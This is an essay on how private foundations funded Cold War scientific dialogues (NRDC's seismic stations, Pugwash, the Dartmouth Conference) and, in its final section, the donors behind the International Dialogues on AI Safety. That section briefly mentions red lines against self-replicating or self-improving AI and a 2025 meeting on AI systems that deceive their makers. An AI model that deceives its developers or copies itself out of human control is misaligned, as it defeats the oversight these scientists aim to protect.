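In September 1987 the two teams set off three chemical explosions near the test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20, to imitate a one-kiloton nuclear test in a cavern. They were assuming that the cavern would weaken the signal by a factor of 50 to 100. All three stations recorded strong signals, including at high frequencies. Waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand reached the instruments about a minute before one of the explosions, and the seismologists could easily tell the two apart. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) quotes Archambeau's conclusion that stations well over 1,000 kilometres away could detect such a test.

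This was good evidence that the proposed network could work, but it came from three explosions in one region. The stations stood on granite, which suited them, and someone planning to cheat could look for a test site where explosions were harder to detect. Archambeau was also testing his own theory.

The stations' second result concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably exceeded that limit. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the strength of the seismic waves that reached distant instruments. But the rock beneath Kazakhstan absorbs less of a wave's energy than the rock beneath Nevada, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks bigger from far away than an equal one in Nevada. An analyst who does not correct for this difference will find violations that did not occur.

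The new stations offered a way to measure the correction. A wave travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan loses as much energy as one going the other way. The American government knew the size of its own tests, so it could compare that size with the signals recorded in Kazakhstan. By April 1987 Cochran was reporting that the preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance. Other seismologists had already begun to doubt the alleged violations, and the project added to their growing case.

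The stations could not record Soviet tests. Gorbachev's government resumed testing on 26 February 1987, and before each test a military officer flew to every station to shut it down and seal the instruments. The Americans then had trouble getting back to restart them, and in the first weeks the stations were not operating about half the time. But NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before. A second agreement that June provided for five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site, which would be allowed to record everything.

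### Washington's reaction

The American government's response was mixed. Before going to Moscow, DeWind and Cochran had briefed the deputy secretary of state, John Whitehead, who wrote back asking them to keep American policy in mind but did not tell them to cancel the trip. The Commerce Department approved the export of the seismometers in just over a week. In its 1986 status report, NRDC described "quiet encouragement" from within the executive branch.

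Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly opposed the project. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the Pentagon's preferred way of measuring explosions. CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb to time the shock wave. It works well on large tests at an agreed place, but it cannot detect a secret test, so it could not help police a complete ban. The Soviet government refused the conditions. Its scientists received visas for one week in November 1986 and had to choose the Nevada sites from California, using slides, maps and rock samples. Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues had in the United States. The comparison was fair about visas, but the Soviet side sealed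 American instruments, a restriction that did not apply in Nevada.

Perle had reason to see the project as political. Its written aims included showing that scientists would work towards "a common goal" of a test ban. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that NRDC officials readily admitted they wanted to push Reagan into negotiations. They briefed members of Congress and appeared on talk shows around the country. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, and NRDC claimed its agreement had helped win over moderates. The House dropped the measure that autumn, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

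NRDC also called itself an "honest broker", which was harder to believe given its politics. Those politics did not make the seismograms inaccurate, however, and the government eventually paid to collect more. Christopher Paine, an aide to Senator Edward Kennedy who later joined NRDC, drafted legislation that moved the project to the Air Force's budget, and the Scripps team continued for another year or two. NRDC had hoped since 1986 to hand the stations over to the government, so in this case the private sponsors' departure was part of the plan.

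The effect on official talks is harder to judge. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to negotiate in stages, beginning with better verification of the existing treaties and with an end to all testing as the distant goal. *Physics Today* suggested that the project might have helped, "for better or worse". The first stage was closer to the Reagan administration's aims than to NRDC's. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear test on the other's territory with CORRTEX. The negotiations ended in 1990 without leading either government to give up testing. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, credit the talks with new inspection procedures and a change in attitudes to Soviet compliance.

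### The Federation and Velikhov's committee

Velikhov also led a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat, and FAS had been talking to its members before NRDC arrived. In 1987 FAS and the committee began a five-year study of how to verify very large cuts in nuclear weapons, including how each country could check that the other had stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for bombs and was destroying warheads. The US government did not want verifiable controls on either, so almost all discussion of them between Americans and Soviets took place outside government.

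Carnegie funded some of the research behind this work. In 1987 it gave Princeton $200,000 over two years for a group under von Hippel and the political scientist Harold Feiveson. The group studied "finite deterrence", in which a country keeps only enough weapons to deter an attack, and how to verify that the rest had been removed and destroyed. The grant was for research at Princeton rather than for the joint project, but von Hippel was central to both.

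The joint group could settle technical disputes that the governments were not addressing. Someone in the Soviet Academy had told Velikhov that an instrument could detect a nuclear warhead from a mile away, which would have made it easy to check whether a warship carried nuclear weapons. The FAS–Soviet group wrote a paper showing that detection from that distance was impossible. Cochran then suggested to Velikhov that they test detectors on a real ship. Velikhov promised to find one, and NRDC spent about $100,000 on equipment before it was certain that he could.

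In 1989 the scientists carried out six experiments on a Soviet ship in the Black Sea. Cochran thought the best instrument was probably a Soviet neutron detector, carried in a helicopter that could fly alongside the ship. It could detect warheads on board but not reliably count them. The experiments confirmed the scientists' doubts about long-range detection. They also showed that the Soviet military would let foreigners point instruments at one of its warheads.

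From 1990 FAS and NRDC organised joint workshops, which drew in more officials. Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister for atomic energy, came to the one in Washington in October 1991. There he met Thomas Neff, an American physicist who proposed that the United States buy uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and burn it in power stations. Mikhailov was the one official who could act on the proposal. Cochran did not hear their conversation and doesn't claim the idea. The governments signed an agreement in 1993, and over two decades 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for roughly 20,000 Hiroshima bombs, became reactor fuel.

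Two months later, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, thousands of its warheads were in Ukraine. NRDC and its colleagues continued the workshops in Kyiv, where they proposed a way to check that the warheads were dismantled without revealing their design. The general in charge of the Soviet warheads would agree only if the American government took part directly. American officials did not want Russians near American warheads, and the scheme went no further.

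### A funder with two governments to please

The Soviet scientists had no foundation of their own to apply to, and Carnegie's charter was one reason an American foundation could not easily fund them. The International Foundation for the Survival and Development of Humanity, launched in Moscow in January 1988, was an attempt to create a funder that both sides would govern. Velikhov chaired it. Its board included Jerome Wiesner, who had long experience of such meetings, and Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had let return from internal exile a year earlier.

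In principle, this arrangement protected independence better than anything Eaton or Ford had offered, since neither side could accuse the other of controlling the money. But roubles were worthless outside the Soviet Union, so the two sides could not contribute equally, and the foundation still depended on Western donors for most of what it wanted to do. It also depended heavily on Velikhov's standing with Gorbachev. It never became an important funder and seems to have faded away after the Soviet Union collapsed.

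### What private money could do, and what Gorbachev did

Some of these projects could not have received government money at the time. The Reagan administration opposed a test ban and was not going to pay for an experiment designed to show that one was practical. Private funders could also act within weeks, while Velikhov's offer lasted. And because NRDC represented only itself, each government could let the project go ahead without conceding anything, and Reagan and Gorbachev could both have ignored it if it had failed.

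But the projects depended on both governments, needing an export licence from one and access from the other, and they stalled whenever either refused. Cochran says his group was "no longer needed" once officials from the American and Russian weapons laboratories began to visit each other in the 1990s.

The largest claims concern Gorbachev. Hamburg credited Carnegie with "linking Mikhail Gorbachev with Western experts" in his first years in power, and wrote that joint study groups contributed to the "new thinking" in Soviet foreign policy. This is possible, since some of the Soviet participants advised Gorbachev, but Hamburg was describing his own programme and gives no example of a decision that changed. The review quoted by Karnofsky has a more direct account, in which Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists, especially his advisers Velikhov and Georgii Arbatov, had been crucial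 in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Gorbachev was speaking to the leading figure in Pugwash and may have been generous, but he had no obvious need to name particular advisers.

If Gorbachev was right, the credit belongs partly to people who had paid for dialogues long before 1983. It is much harder to credit the seismic project, because Gorbachev had stopped testing ten months before NRDC signed any agreement. He already listened to Velikhov, whom the American foundations neither chose nor paid. The foundations gave Velikhov American partners and some striking results to take back to the Kremlin.

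Cochran says Velikhov was using the Americans to promote *glasnost*, Gorbachev's policy of openness. In September 1987 three congressmen who had come to see the seismic stations also got permission to visit a secret radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Reagan administration said violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The visitors concluded that the radar would break the treaty if it ever operated, though it was poorly suited to the missile-defence role the Pentagon suspected. They also annoyed their hosts by calling the building "shoddy". These criticisms count against the suspicion that American foundations were simply paying for Soviet publicity. Two years later the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down.

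## How long sponsors stay: Kettering, MacArthur and Pugwash today

The Kettering Foundation of Dayton, Ohio, supported the Dartmouth Conference, a series of private talks between Americans and Russians, for about half a century. No other American foundation seems to have supported one dialogue for so long. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders of nuclear work since the 1980s, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. Kettering stayed partly because of the kind of foundation it was, but the Dartmouth Conference may now have ended.

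### A week in New Hampshire

Norman Cousins, who edited the *Saturday Review* and campaigned against nuclear tests, suggested in 1959 that prominent American and Soviet citizens should meet. President Eisenhower approved, and ten Soviet guests came to Dartmouth College from 28 October to 4 November 1960. Scientists were a small minority at these citizens' talks. A playwright led the Soviet group, which also included a composer, a film director and a Baptist leader. Its one obvious natural scientist was Irina Logunova, a radiologist. The Americans included the diplomat George Kennan, the choreographer Agnes de Mille and Jerome Wiesner, who ran an electronics laboratory at MIT. The two groups discussed arms control, aid to poor countries and the psychology of peace.

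According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960), the college provided only the facilities, while the Ford Foundation paid for the Americans and the meeting. Ford's director for international affairs sat on the planning committee, his associate director joined the discussions, and the planners consulted the State Department. Eaton never had that much influence over a scientists' conference. The *New York Times* expected some readers to fear that the Soviets had "hoodwinked" another group of Americans. It responded by naming Kennan and other respectable participants, and it congratulated the foundation.

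In September Wiesner had told Aleksandr Topchiev that American scientists might face attacks at home for going to a Pugwash conference in Moscow. A few weeks later, just before the presidential election, he and the economist Walt Rostow met ten Soviet guests in New Hampshire. Sachse's claim that the two men made contact with the Soviets before Kennedy's election would fit the date of this meeting, but not the dates of the Moscow conference. Meeting at an American college, with Ford's money and the State Department's knowledge, was evidently safer than going to Moscow under the Pugwash name, which people associated with Eaton.

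The third conference, in October 1962, coincided with the Cuban missile crisis. Cousins later said that discussions there led to his becoming a go-between for Khrushchev, Pope John XXIII and Kennedy, and that his mission freed a Catholic bishop from long imprisonment. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.-Soviet Understanding* relies only on his account. If he was right, the conference had a real result, but nobody could have promised it to a funder in advance.

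### Kettering takes over

After a meeting in Leningrad in 1964, the Dartmouth conferences stopped because of the Vietnam War and did not resume until 1969. The interpreter Alla Bobrysheva, who had been at the first conference, recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Alla Bobroshova interview* that Kettering joined when they resumed. A shortage of money probably did not cause the break, since Paul Doty's arms control committee had a grant from Ford and still lost touch with its Soviet counterparts for part of the same period.

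Kettering was looking for projects of its own at the time. It had given up most of its grantmaking in 1968 to concentrate on its own research, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024). Cousins, who was also a trustee, helped turn the foundation towards international affairs. The foundation's *Breaking Barriers in United States-Russia Relations* describes the dialogue as continuous research on citizen diplomacy and argues that relations between states that distrust each other are too unpredictable for occasional contact to teach anyone much.

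That description let Kettering count a conference as work done even if it changed no government's policy, because Kettering could treat each further meeting as another year of observations. Other funders struggle to justify such meetings, since a grantmaker who has paid for two years of talks will want to know what the talks achieved.

The foundation also chose many of the people it was observing. George Sherry, an American participant, said in Russian Peace and Democracy's *George Sherry (Dartmouth Group), 1992* that Kettering's top officials and some of the leading participants decided who took part. By the strict definition, the American side was not independent of its sponsor. It did gain experienced staff, such as Philip Stewart, a political scientist and Kettering associate who was executive director from 1972 to 1990 and returned as co-moderator in 2000, according to the Wilson Center's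 *Philip D. Stewart*.

The banker David Rockefeller was among the American regulars. Any Rockefeller money was probably a secondary source, since Dartmouth's magazine credits Ford with funding the 1960 meeting and Kettering with funding the 1972 one.

### Afghanistan and the Soviet collapse

The invasion of Afghanistan disrupted the conferences less than the Vietnam War had. The two sides met in Moscow in 1981 and again in 1984, when eighteen Americans and twelve Soviets spent four days in closed sessions. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record* gives the talks too much credit for keeping communication open through the shooting down of the American U-2 spy plane, the Berlin crisis and Vietnam. The plane came down almost six months before the first conference, and the conferences stopped for about four and a half years during the Vietnam War.

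In the early 1980s Dartmouth also set up smaller task forces that met between the main conferences. One dealt with regional conflicts. Another, on arms control, met fifteen times in about ten years under Doty and Georgii Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on American affairs. Doty's earlier committee had closed in 1975 when its Ford grant ran out, so some of the discussions Ford had funded continued within Dartmouth.

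Dartmouth can call itself the longest continuous dialogue between the two countries because of its task forces. The full conference met in 1990 and then not again for more than twenty years. Members of the regional task force spent much of that time working on other countries' wars, including through a dialogue between the sides in Tajikistan's civil war. That dialogue had run for nine years by the time of the event announced in the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Dialogue Sustained*. Dartmouth continued without a break after the Soviet collapse only if a handful of specialists meeting under the old name count as the same dialogue.

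Carnegie Corporation of New York helped to pay for the task force on American–Russian relations, each time with a grant it described as one-time or final. *International Institute for Sustained Dialogue*, its list of grants to the body that grew out of the task force, describes the first, in June 2009, as "one-time funding". A "final grant" followed in June 2011, and another "final grant" in March 2014, days after Russian soldiers took control of Crimea.

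The United States then suspended most routine official contacts with Russia, and Kettering proposed reviving the full conference. Delegates met in Ohio that November and in the Russian town of Suzdal in March 2015. The Christian Science Monitor's *A glimpse of US-Russia goodwill, through citizen dialogue* calls the Suzdal meeting the first plenary since 1990. Kettering again paid for the American team.

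The Russians now had a private sponsor as well. Yuri Shafranik, a Siberian oilman and former energy minister, co-chaired their delegation, and his foundation paid for their participation. During the Cold War, the Soviet state had approved and briefed delegates to such meetings. The new delegates were still not independent of the Kremlin, because Shafranik, as a former minister in the oil business, had good reason to stay in its favor.

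The journalist Linda Feldmann attended the June 2018 meeting in Washington. She reported in *Amid growing tensions with Russia, a push for meaningful dialogue* that some Russians had dropped out at the last minute, and one had walked off the plane in Moscow. Some worried about their welcome in America, and others about looking "pro-American" at home. In 2017 American dignitaries had cancelled nearly all their meetings with the Russian visitors, but in 2018 members of both houses of Congress met one of the Russian co-chairmen. Kettering sponsored both years' meetings, so the change had more to do with the mood in Washington than with who was paying.

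Most of what the public knows about these meetings comes from the *Monitor*, which had ties to the meetings and to Kettering. Kettering sought a journalist to join the delegation, and Feldmann took part from 2015. Katherine Fanning, who edited the newspaper in the 1980s, later chaired Kettering's board. Feldmann still reported the common criticism that such meetings are just talk. John Beyrle, a delegate and former ambassador to Moscow, replied that governments need dialogue for its own sake when they hardly speak.

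### Does the Dartmouth Conference still meet?

The delegates met on Zoom in June 2021, a week before Presidents Biden and Putin held a summit. *How US-Russian citizens' diplomacy caught fire* (Feldmann, 2021) reported that the most fruitful contacts by then were among librarians, doctors and clergy, and that firefighters had just formed their own group. There is no public evidence that the conference has met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, or that anyone is paying for it now. In Dartmouth College's *Matthew A Rojansky*, Matthew Rojansky uses the past tense for his job as its American executive secretary. The conference has probably lapsed, though a group that prizes privacy could be meeting without announcing it.

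Sharon Davies, a lawyer and former college provost, became Kettering's president in April 2022, soon after the invasion. Kettering Foundation (2022) described this as its first change of leadership since 1981. *In Defense of Democracy*, the foundation's summary of her strategic plan, cites the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and calls for a campaign against such threats. The foundation's three aims became citizen engagement, accountable government and countering authoritarianism. The 2023 report's section on work abroad mentions visits to Argentina, Japan, the Dominican Republic, South Africa and New Zealand, but not the Dartmouth Conference.

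The war began within weeks of the new president's arrival, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The war alone could have stopped the meetings, as the Vietnam War did. But a foundation that campaigns against authoritarianism would also find it awkward to restart talks with delegates who can take part only if the Kremlin tolerates them. Kettering once said that its only political agenda in the dialogue was good relations with other countries, particularly Russia and China, but it would have trouble persuading Moscow of that today.

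Some unofficial talks with Russians have continued. Stimson Center's *The Trialogue* describes meetings of American, Russian and Chinese experts in third-party countries. The Middlebury Institute in California started the series and handed it to Stimson, a Washington think tank, in 2025, so at least one dialogue has recently continued after a change of host.

### Merck and MacArthur leave

The John Merck Fund, a family foundation, made 482 disarmament grants between 1987 and 2001, worth $16.5 million, or about $34,000 each on average. The money went mainly to think tanks, advocates and local groups near American weapons plants, and little of it, if any, seems to have paid for meetings with foreign scientists. The fund explains in *Disarmament Grantmaking* that it stopped making these grants to expand its environmental work, where a foundation of its size had a better chance of changing something.

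The fund's own record supports that reasoning. Its proudest example from the weapons plants is a 1999 legal settlement in which 39 organisations, several of them its grantees, won more public oversight of how the Department of Energy handled radioactive waste. A funder spending about $1 million a year can take some credit for a local settlement, but it can hardly show that its money changed the size of an arsenal. The fund kept supporting the local groups for five more years under its environmental programme.

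Between 2014 and 2020, MacArthur gave about $15 million a year to nuclear work, almost a third of the roughly $47 million private philanthropy gave each year. In June 2021 it announced its exit and a final round of grants worth $30 million over three years.

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated the funding gap that would remain once MacArthur's last grants ended after 2023. Alexandra Toma, who had long experience with a network of peace and security funders, subtracted MacArthur's $15 million and added $10 million from Longview Philanthropy, which was starting a nuclear programme. That left a total of $42 million and a gap of about $5 million a year. The estimate depended heavily on Longview, since the gap would have doubled if this new funder had given only half of what it expected to.

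Toma wanted new donors to enter the field, and a fund run by the charity Founders Pledge helped pay for her report, so she had reason to stress the danger. But she also pointed out that the total could understate the loss. MacArthur had supported several organisations that had few other large funders, and an equal sum from Longview would not necessarily reach them. She valued MacArthur's large, flexible, multi-year grants and expected many experts to leave the field when they stopped.

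Longview also had its own reasons for caring about nuclear war. Carl Robichaud, who moved there from Carnegie Corporation to help lead the programme, argued that even a nuclear war that humanity survived could make other catastrophes more likely, including ones caused by advanced AI. A dialogue that suited MacArthur might not suit a donor with that concern.

It is unclear whether the field as a whole ended up $5 million short, but the funders of one organisation give some idea of what changed. By April 2026 the European Leadership Network listed MacArthur, the Hewlett Foundation, Ploughshares and the US State Department's arms control bureau as past funders. Its current funders included Carnegie, Longview and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. The network had found replacements, but it is well connected in several capitals and can apply to foreign ministries. A small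 research group with one large American grant would have had fewer funders to approach. The need for such work had not shrunk, because the New START treaty, whose extension the Dartmouth delegates had celebrated in 2021, reached its expiry date in February 2026.

### Pugwash and its two-year grants

Pugwash still depends partly on short grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *US Pugwash*, a list of the foundation's grants to the American group, begins in April 2004 with a 43-month grant for talks on South Asian security. Four grants for talks on the Middle East followed between 2007 and 2013, then two for general or core support in 2015 and 2017. Most lasted 24 months, and Carnegie usually made a new one as the last one ended. It supported Pugwash almost without a break from 2004 to the end of 2019, but never committed to more than about three and a half years at a time.

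Carnegie's next listed grant came on 11 December 2025, six years after the previous one should have expired. It gives US Pugwash general support for 24 months. Carnegie calls it a renewal, which may mean that it helped US Pugwash in some other way in between, or only that it was returning to an old grantee. The grant is for new initiatives and for preparing younger scientists to do research and diplomacy on nuclear dangers. Carnegie also mentions Pugwash's new leadership and the threats from advanced technologies.

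The list gives no amounts, so it does not show how much Pugwash depends on Carnegie. The 2017 grant went to US Pugwash but was for core support of the conferences as a whole, which suggests that American money reaches Pugwash through the American group. National groups elsewhere still raise funds for meetings, as they did in the 1960s.

Carnegie's interest in South Asia and the Middle East matched a change in Pugwash's work. The Italian physicist Paolo Cotta-Ramusino became secretary general in 2002 and concentrated on conflicts that might lead to the use or spread of nuclear weapons, such as the one between India and Pakistan. *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025) reports that some older members disliked this and thought arms control between Russia and the West was slipping off the agenda. It also notes that terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, another of Pugwash's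 new subjects, was becoming a priority for American foundations.

Pugwash was already working on the Middle East and South Asia before the first Carnegie grant on the list, which suggests that it did not choose those regions for the money. It had held workshops on the Middle East since 1991 and regular meetings in South Asia since the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998. The grant came six years after those tests. Christiansen and Simonen, who both hold positions in Pugwash, give much of the credit for the new direction to Cotta-Ramusino's forceful personality. Carnegie's money probably made it easier for Pugwash to hold so many meetings on those regions and harder for the older members to argue for fewer.

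### Why foundations leave

A new president is one of the most likely reasons for a foundation to change course. David Hamburg took Carnegie into nuclear work within about a year of arriving in 1983. MacArthur announced its exit two years after John Palfrey became its president. At Kettering, David Mathews stayed for 41 years and spoke up for the Dartmouth Conference himself. The board approved a new strategy within about fifteen months of his departure. These cases don't prove that the presidents alone made the difference, since trustees often appoint someone new because they already want a change. Still, when a dialogue relies on one foundation, the retirement of that foundation's president probably puts its funding at risk.

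Short grants add to the problem. Sherry said that Dartmouth's plenary met every year and a half or two years, so a 24-month grant might cover only one full meeting. The organisers would then have to apply for more money with very little to report. Carnegie's repeated "final" grants to the Dartmouth task force show that a programme officer can sometimes find a way to continue funding, but the organisers could not have counted on that and could hardly have hired anyone on that basis.

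Foundations also want measurable results. MacArthur had made nuclear work one of its "Big Bets", programmes meant to bring about large changes within a limited time. It left the field after an outside evaluation gave it little reason to think it would reach its goal. Dialogues do badly by this standard. Christiansen and Simonen, who know Pugwash from the inside and admire it, write that whether it had any impact in the countries they studied is "quite subjective".

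There is also a case for leaving. Toma describes funders who, out of habit, pride or friendship, keep a favourite organisation on "philanthropic life-support" for years as its only donor, without ever giving it enough to do its work properly. She thinks some groups should merge or close. Her argument is about nuclear organisations in general, and it applies less well to dialogues. A dialogue may look useless for a decade and then be the only group still talking when a crisis comes, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will be.

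Sometimes the host country forces a funder out. MacArthur opened an office in Moscow in 1992. From 2012, Russian groups had to register as "foreign agents" if they took foreign money and engaged in what the state considered politics. A law of May 2015 let prosecutors ban foreign organisations as "undesirable", and Russians who kept working with a banned organisation risked fines and eventually prison. That July the upper house of parliament put MacArthur on a list of organisations to investigate, and MacArthur closed the office before any ban. China also restricts foreign organisations.

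Laws like these threaten the people who receive the money more than the foundation that sends it. An American foundation can close an office and spend its money elsewhere, but a physicist in Moscow still has to live there. The revived Dartmouth Conference partly solved this problem because Shafranik's foundation paid for the Russian delegates and Kettering paid for the Americans, so no Russian had to take an American foundation's money to attend.

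## The donors behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety

On 31 October 2023, as MacArthur's last nuclear grants were coming to an end, scientists from China and the West met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, to discuss the risks of AI. About twenty people signed their statement, nearly as many as had gone to Pugwash in 1957. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page kept by the research non-profit FAR.AI, four computer scientists convened the meeting. They were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

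The group has met four more times. In Beijing in March 2024, it proposed "red lines" for AI developers, including a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help. It discussed how governments could prepare for an AI emergency in Venice that September, and AI systems that deceive their makers in Shanghai in July 2025. Its fifth meeting was in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the participants, including all four founders, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks by people using AI. The scientists also take their statements to people with power. They met senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and a group of policymakers joined them on the second day in Venice.

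The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) runs the series, usually with a partner. In Venice the partner was the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, and the scientists met in the institute's house, the Casa dei Tre Oci. In Shanghai the partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute that builds large AI models. The University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting. FAR.AI's page lists no partner for Beijing, where the group met in a luxury hotel, the Aman Summer Palace.

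### From project to charity

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI on the Ditchley meeting and then founded SAIF. Unlike Pugwash in 1957, SAIF had a fiscal sponsor, FAR.AI, so donors could support the dialogue before it had its own charity.

FAR.AI gives two dates for the separation. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* puts it in the second half of 2024, but *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announces on 1 May 2025 that the two teams have just finished the transfer. Moving staff, contracts and money could easily have taken that long. The press release on the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), still describes SAIF as a fiscally sponsored project. FAR.AI was therefore the charity behind the first three meetings, and Shanghai was the first SAIF ran after the transfer was complete.

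Both organisations had always intended to separate, and they did so on good terms. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity. The Shanghai meeting took place less than three months after the announcement, so IDAIS has already survived the departure of one sponsor. This departure was easy to survive because it was planned and the sponsor left behind an organisation able to do the work.

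### The grants

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, an endowed foundation in California, has been the most open about its support. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, whose title seems to be SAIF's legal name, lists two twelve-month grants explicitly for IDAIS, one of $300,000 in 2025 and one of $150,000 in 2026.

Coefficient Giving gave more money but published fewer details. *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*, published under its old name, Open Philanthropy, records two grants totalling $1,167,513 to support SAIF's "work on AI policy". It gives no dates or terms and does not mention IDAIS. The title suggests that the grants were core support for running costs. But SAIF also does research, advises other non-profits and holds workshops, so some of the money may have had little to do with the dialogues.

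Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, may have given another $500,000 in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him and other donors to make. This sum is much less certain than the others. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*, an online reference page, instead lists $580,000 in general support for 2024, without naming the donor. This could be Tallinn's grant at a different value or a separate grant from someone else. It could even be one of Coefficient Giving's two grants counted twice, since half of their total is about $584,000.

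| Donor | Year | Sum | Term | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Not stated | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Not stated | SAIF's work on AI policy | Open Philanthropy |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | 12 months | IDAIS | Packard Foundation |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | 12 months | Core support for IDAIS | Packard Foundation |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $500,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Unconfirmed |
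| Unknown | 2024 | About $580,000 | Unknown | General support of SAIF | Longterm Wiki only; may repeat another row |

The confirmed grants total $1,617,513, of which Coefficient Giving provided 72 per cent. If Tallinn did give $500,000, Coefficient Giving's share falls to 55 per cent. The share also depends on the source of the unexplained $580,000. It would be 43 per cent if that money came from another donor on top of Tallinn's grant, and almost 80 per cent if it was a third grant from Coefficient Giving and Tallinn gave nothing. Coefficient Giving is the largest known donor in all of these cases.

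SAIF still depends less on Coefficient Giving than Pugwash did on Eaton in 1957, when he paid for almost everything. But SAIF would probably be in trouble if Coefficient Giving changed its strategy, because Packard's latest grant would replace only a small part of the lost money.

Packard's 2026 grant was half the size of its 2025 grant. The 2025 grant came from a budget for "Special Initiatives", while the 2026 grant came from a programme on democracy, rights and governance, and Packard describes it as core support. The move to a regular programme may mean that Packard plans to keep funding SAIF. Twelve months is still a short term, half the length of most of Carnegie's grants to US Pugwash. Each of the last two gaps between IDAIS meetings lasted most of a year, so a Packard grant might pay for only one meeting before SAIF has to apply again.

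### What is missing

The largest gap in the funding record is for the first three meetings. Because SAIF was then part of FAR.AI, a donor who supported the Ditchley, Beijing or Venice meeting may have made the grant to FAR.AI, and the public record of that grant might not mention IDAIS. Money from Coefficient Giving and Tallinn could have covered some of the costs, but it is not clear who paid for the country house near Oxford in 2023 or the luxury hotel in Beijing a little over four months later.

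SAIF's tax returns would show how much money the table misses, because an American charity has to publish its annual return, which includes its total income. The public copy does not have to name the donors, however, so even a complete set of returns might leave Coefficient Giving's exact share unknown.

Contributions in kind are missing too. They don't appear as grants, just as Betty Royon's typing never appeared in Eaton's donations. The Berggruen Institute provided a house in Venice that SAIF would otherwise have had to rent, which makes it a sponsor even if it never gave SAIF any money. The three partners since then may have provided rooms, staff or meals.

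There is no public account of who pays for the Chinese participants' flights and hotel rooms. The two Shanghai partners may have paid for some or all of the 2025 meeting, or they may equally have lent only their names and a conference room while SAIF paid. The funding matters more for IDAIS than it would for an ordinary academic conference because either arrangement invites political criticism, which is easier to make when the arrangement is not public. A Chinese critic can call the meetings a foreign project if Western donors pay for everyone, while a Western critic can say that the Chinese government is buying influence over a statement on AI safety if the Shanghai AI Laboratory pays for the Chinese delegates.

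### Company money and company people

The clearest limit on SAIF's funding is that it "does not receive funding from any corporate AI labs", according to FAR.AI's page. This describes SAIF's practice, and it is not clear whether the board has made it a policy that would still bind SAIF when funding is short. The wording is also fairly narrow. It would not exclude a private donor who owns shares in an AI company, or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models but is not a corporation.

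FAR.AI is less strict about its own funding. It limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10 per cent of its annual revenue, according to *We are committed to transparency*. If that limit already applied in 2023 and 2024, FAR.AI, which was legally responsible for the first three meetings, could have taken some company money, though not necessarily for IDAIS. A complete ban is easier for outsiders to check and believe, and a small non-profit can more easily afford one when a large grantmaker covers its running costs.

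Two of the donors in the table, Packard and Tallinn, also give alongside AI companies to the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum is an industry body for the largest AI developers, and the fund pays for outside research on making their models safer. A separate organisation, Meridian Prime, administers the fund. There is no sign that any of the fund's money has reached SAIF, but the overlap shows how few donors this field has.

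SAIF lets company staff attend the meetings. In Beijing, the signatories included the chief executives of two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and RealAI, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American company Anthropic, signed in Venice, along with Zhipu's chief scientist. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Bowman as a signatory again in Shanghai, along with a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun and an American researcher who advised xAI. Nobody on the signatory lists for the first four meetings worked for OpenAI or Google.

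Inviting these people makes sense because a red line that no developer has discussed is unlikely to hold, and during the Cold War the scientists with access to government were often the most useful delegates. But companies can influence the statements without donating, since their employees are present when the scientists agree on the text. A ban on company money doesn't prevent that, though it does prevent a company from threatening to withdraw its support if it dislikes the result.

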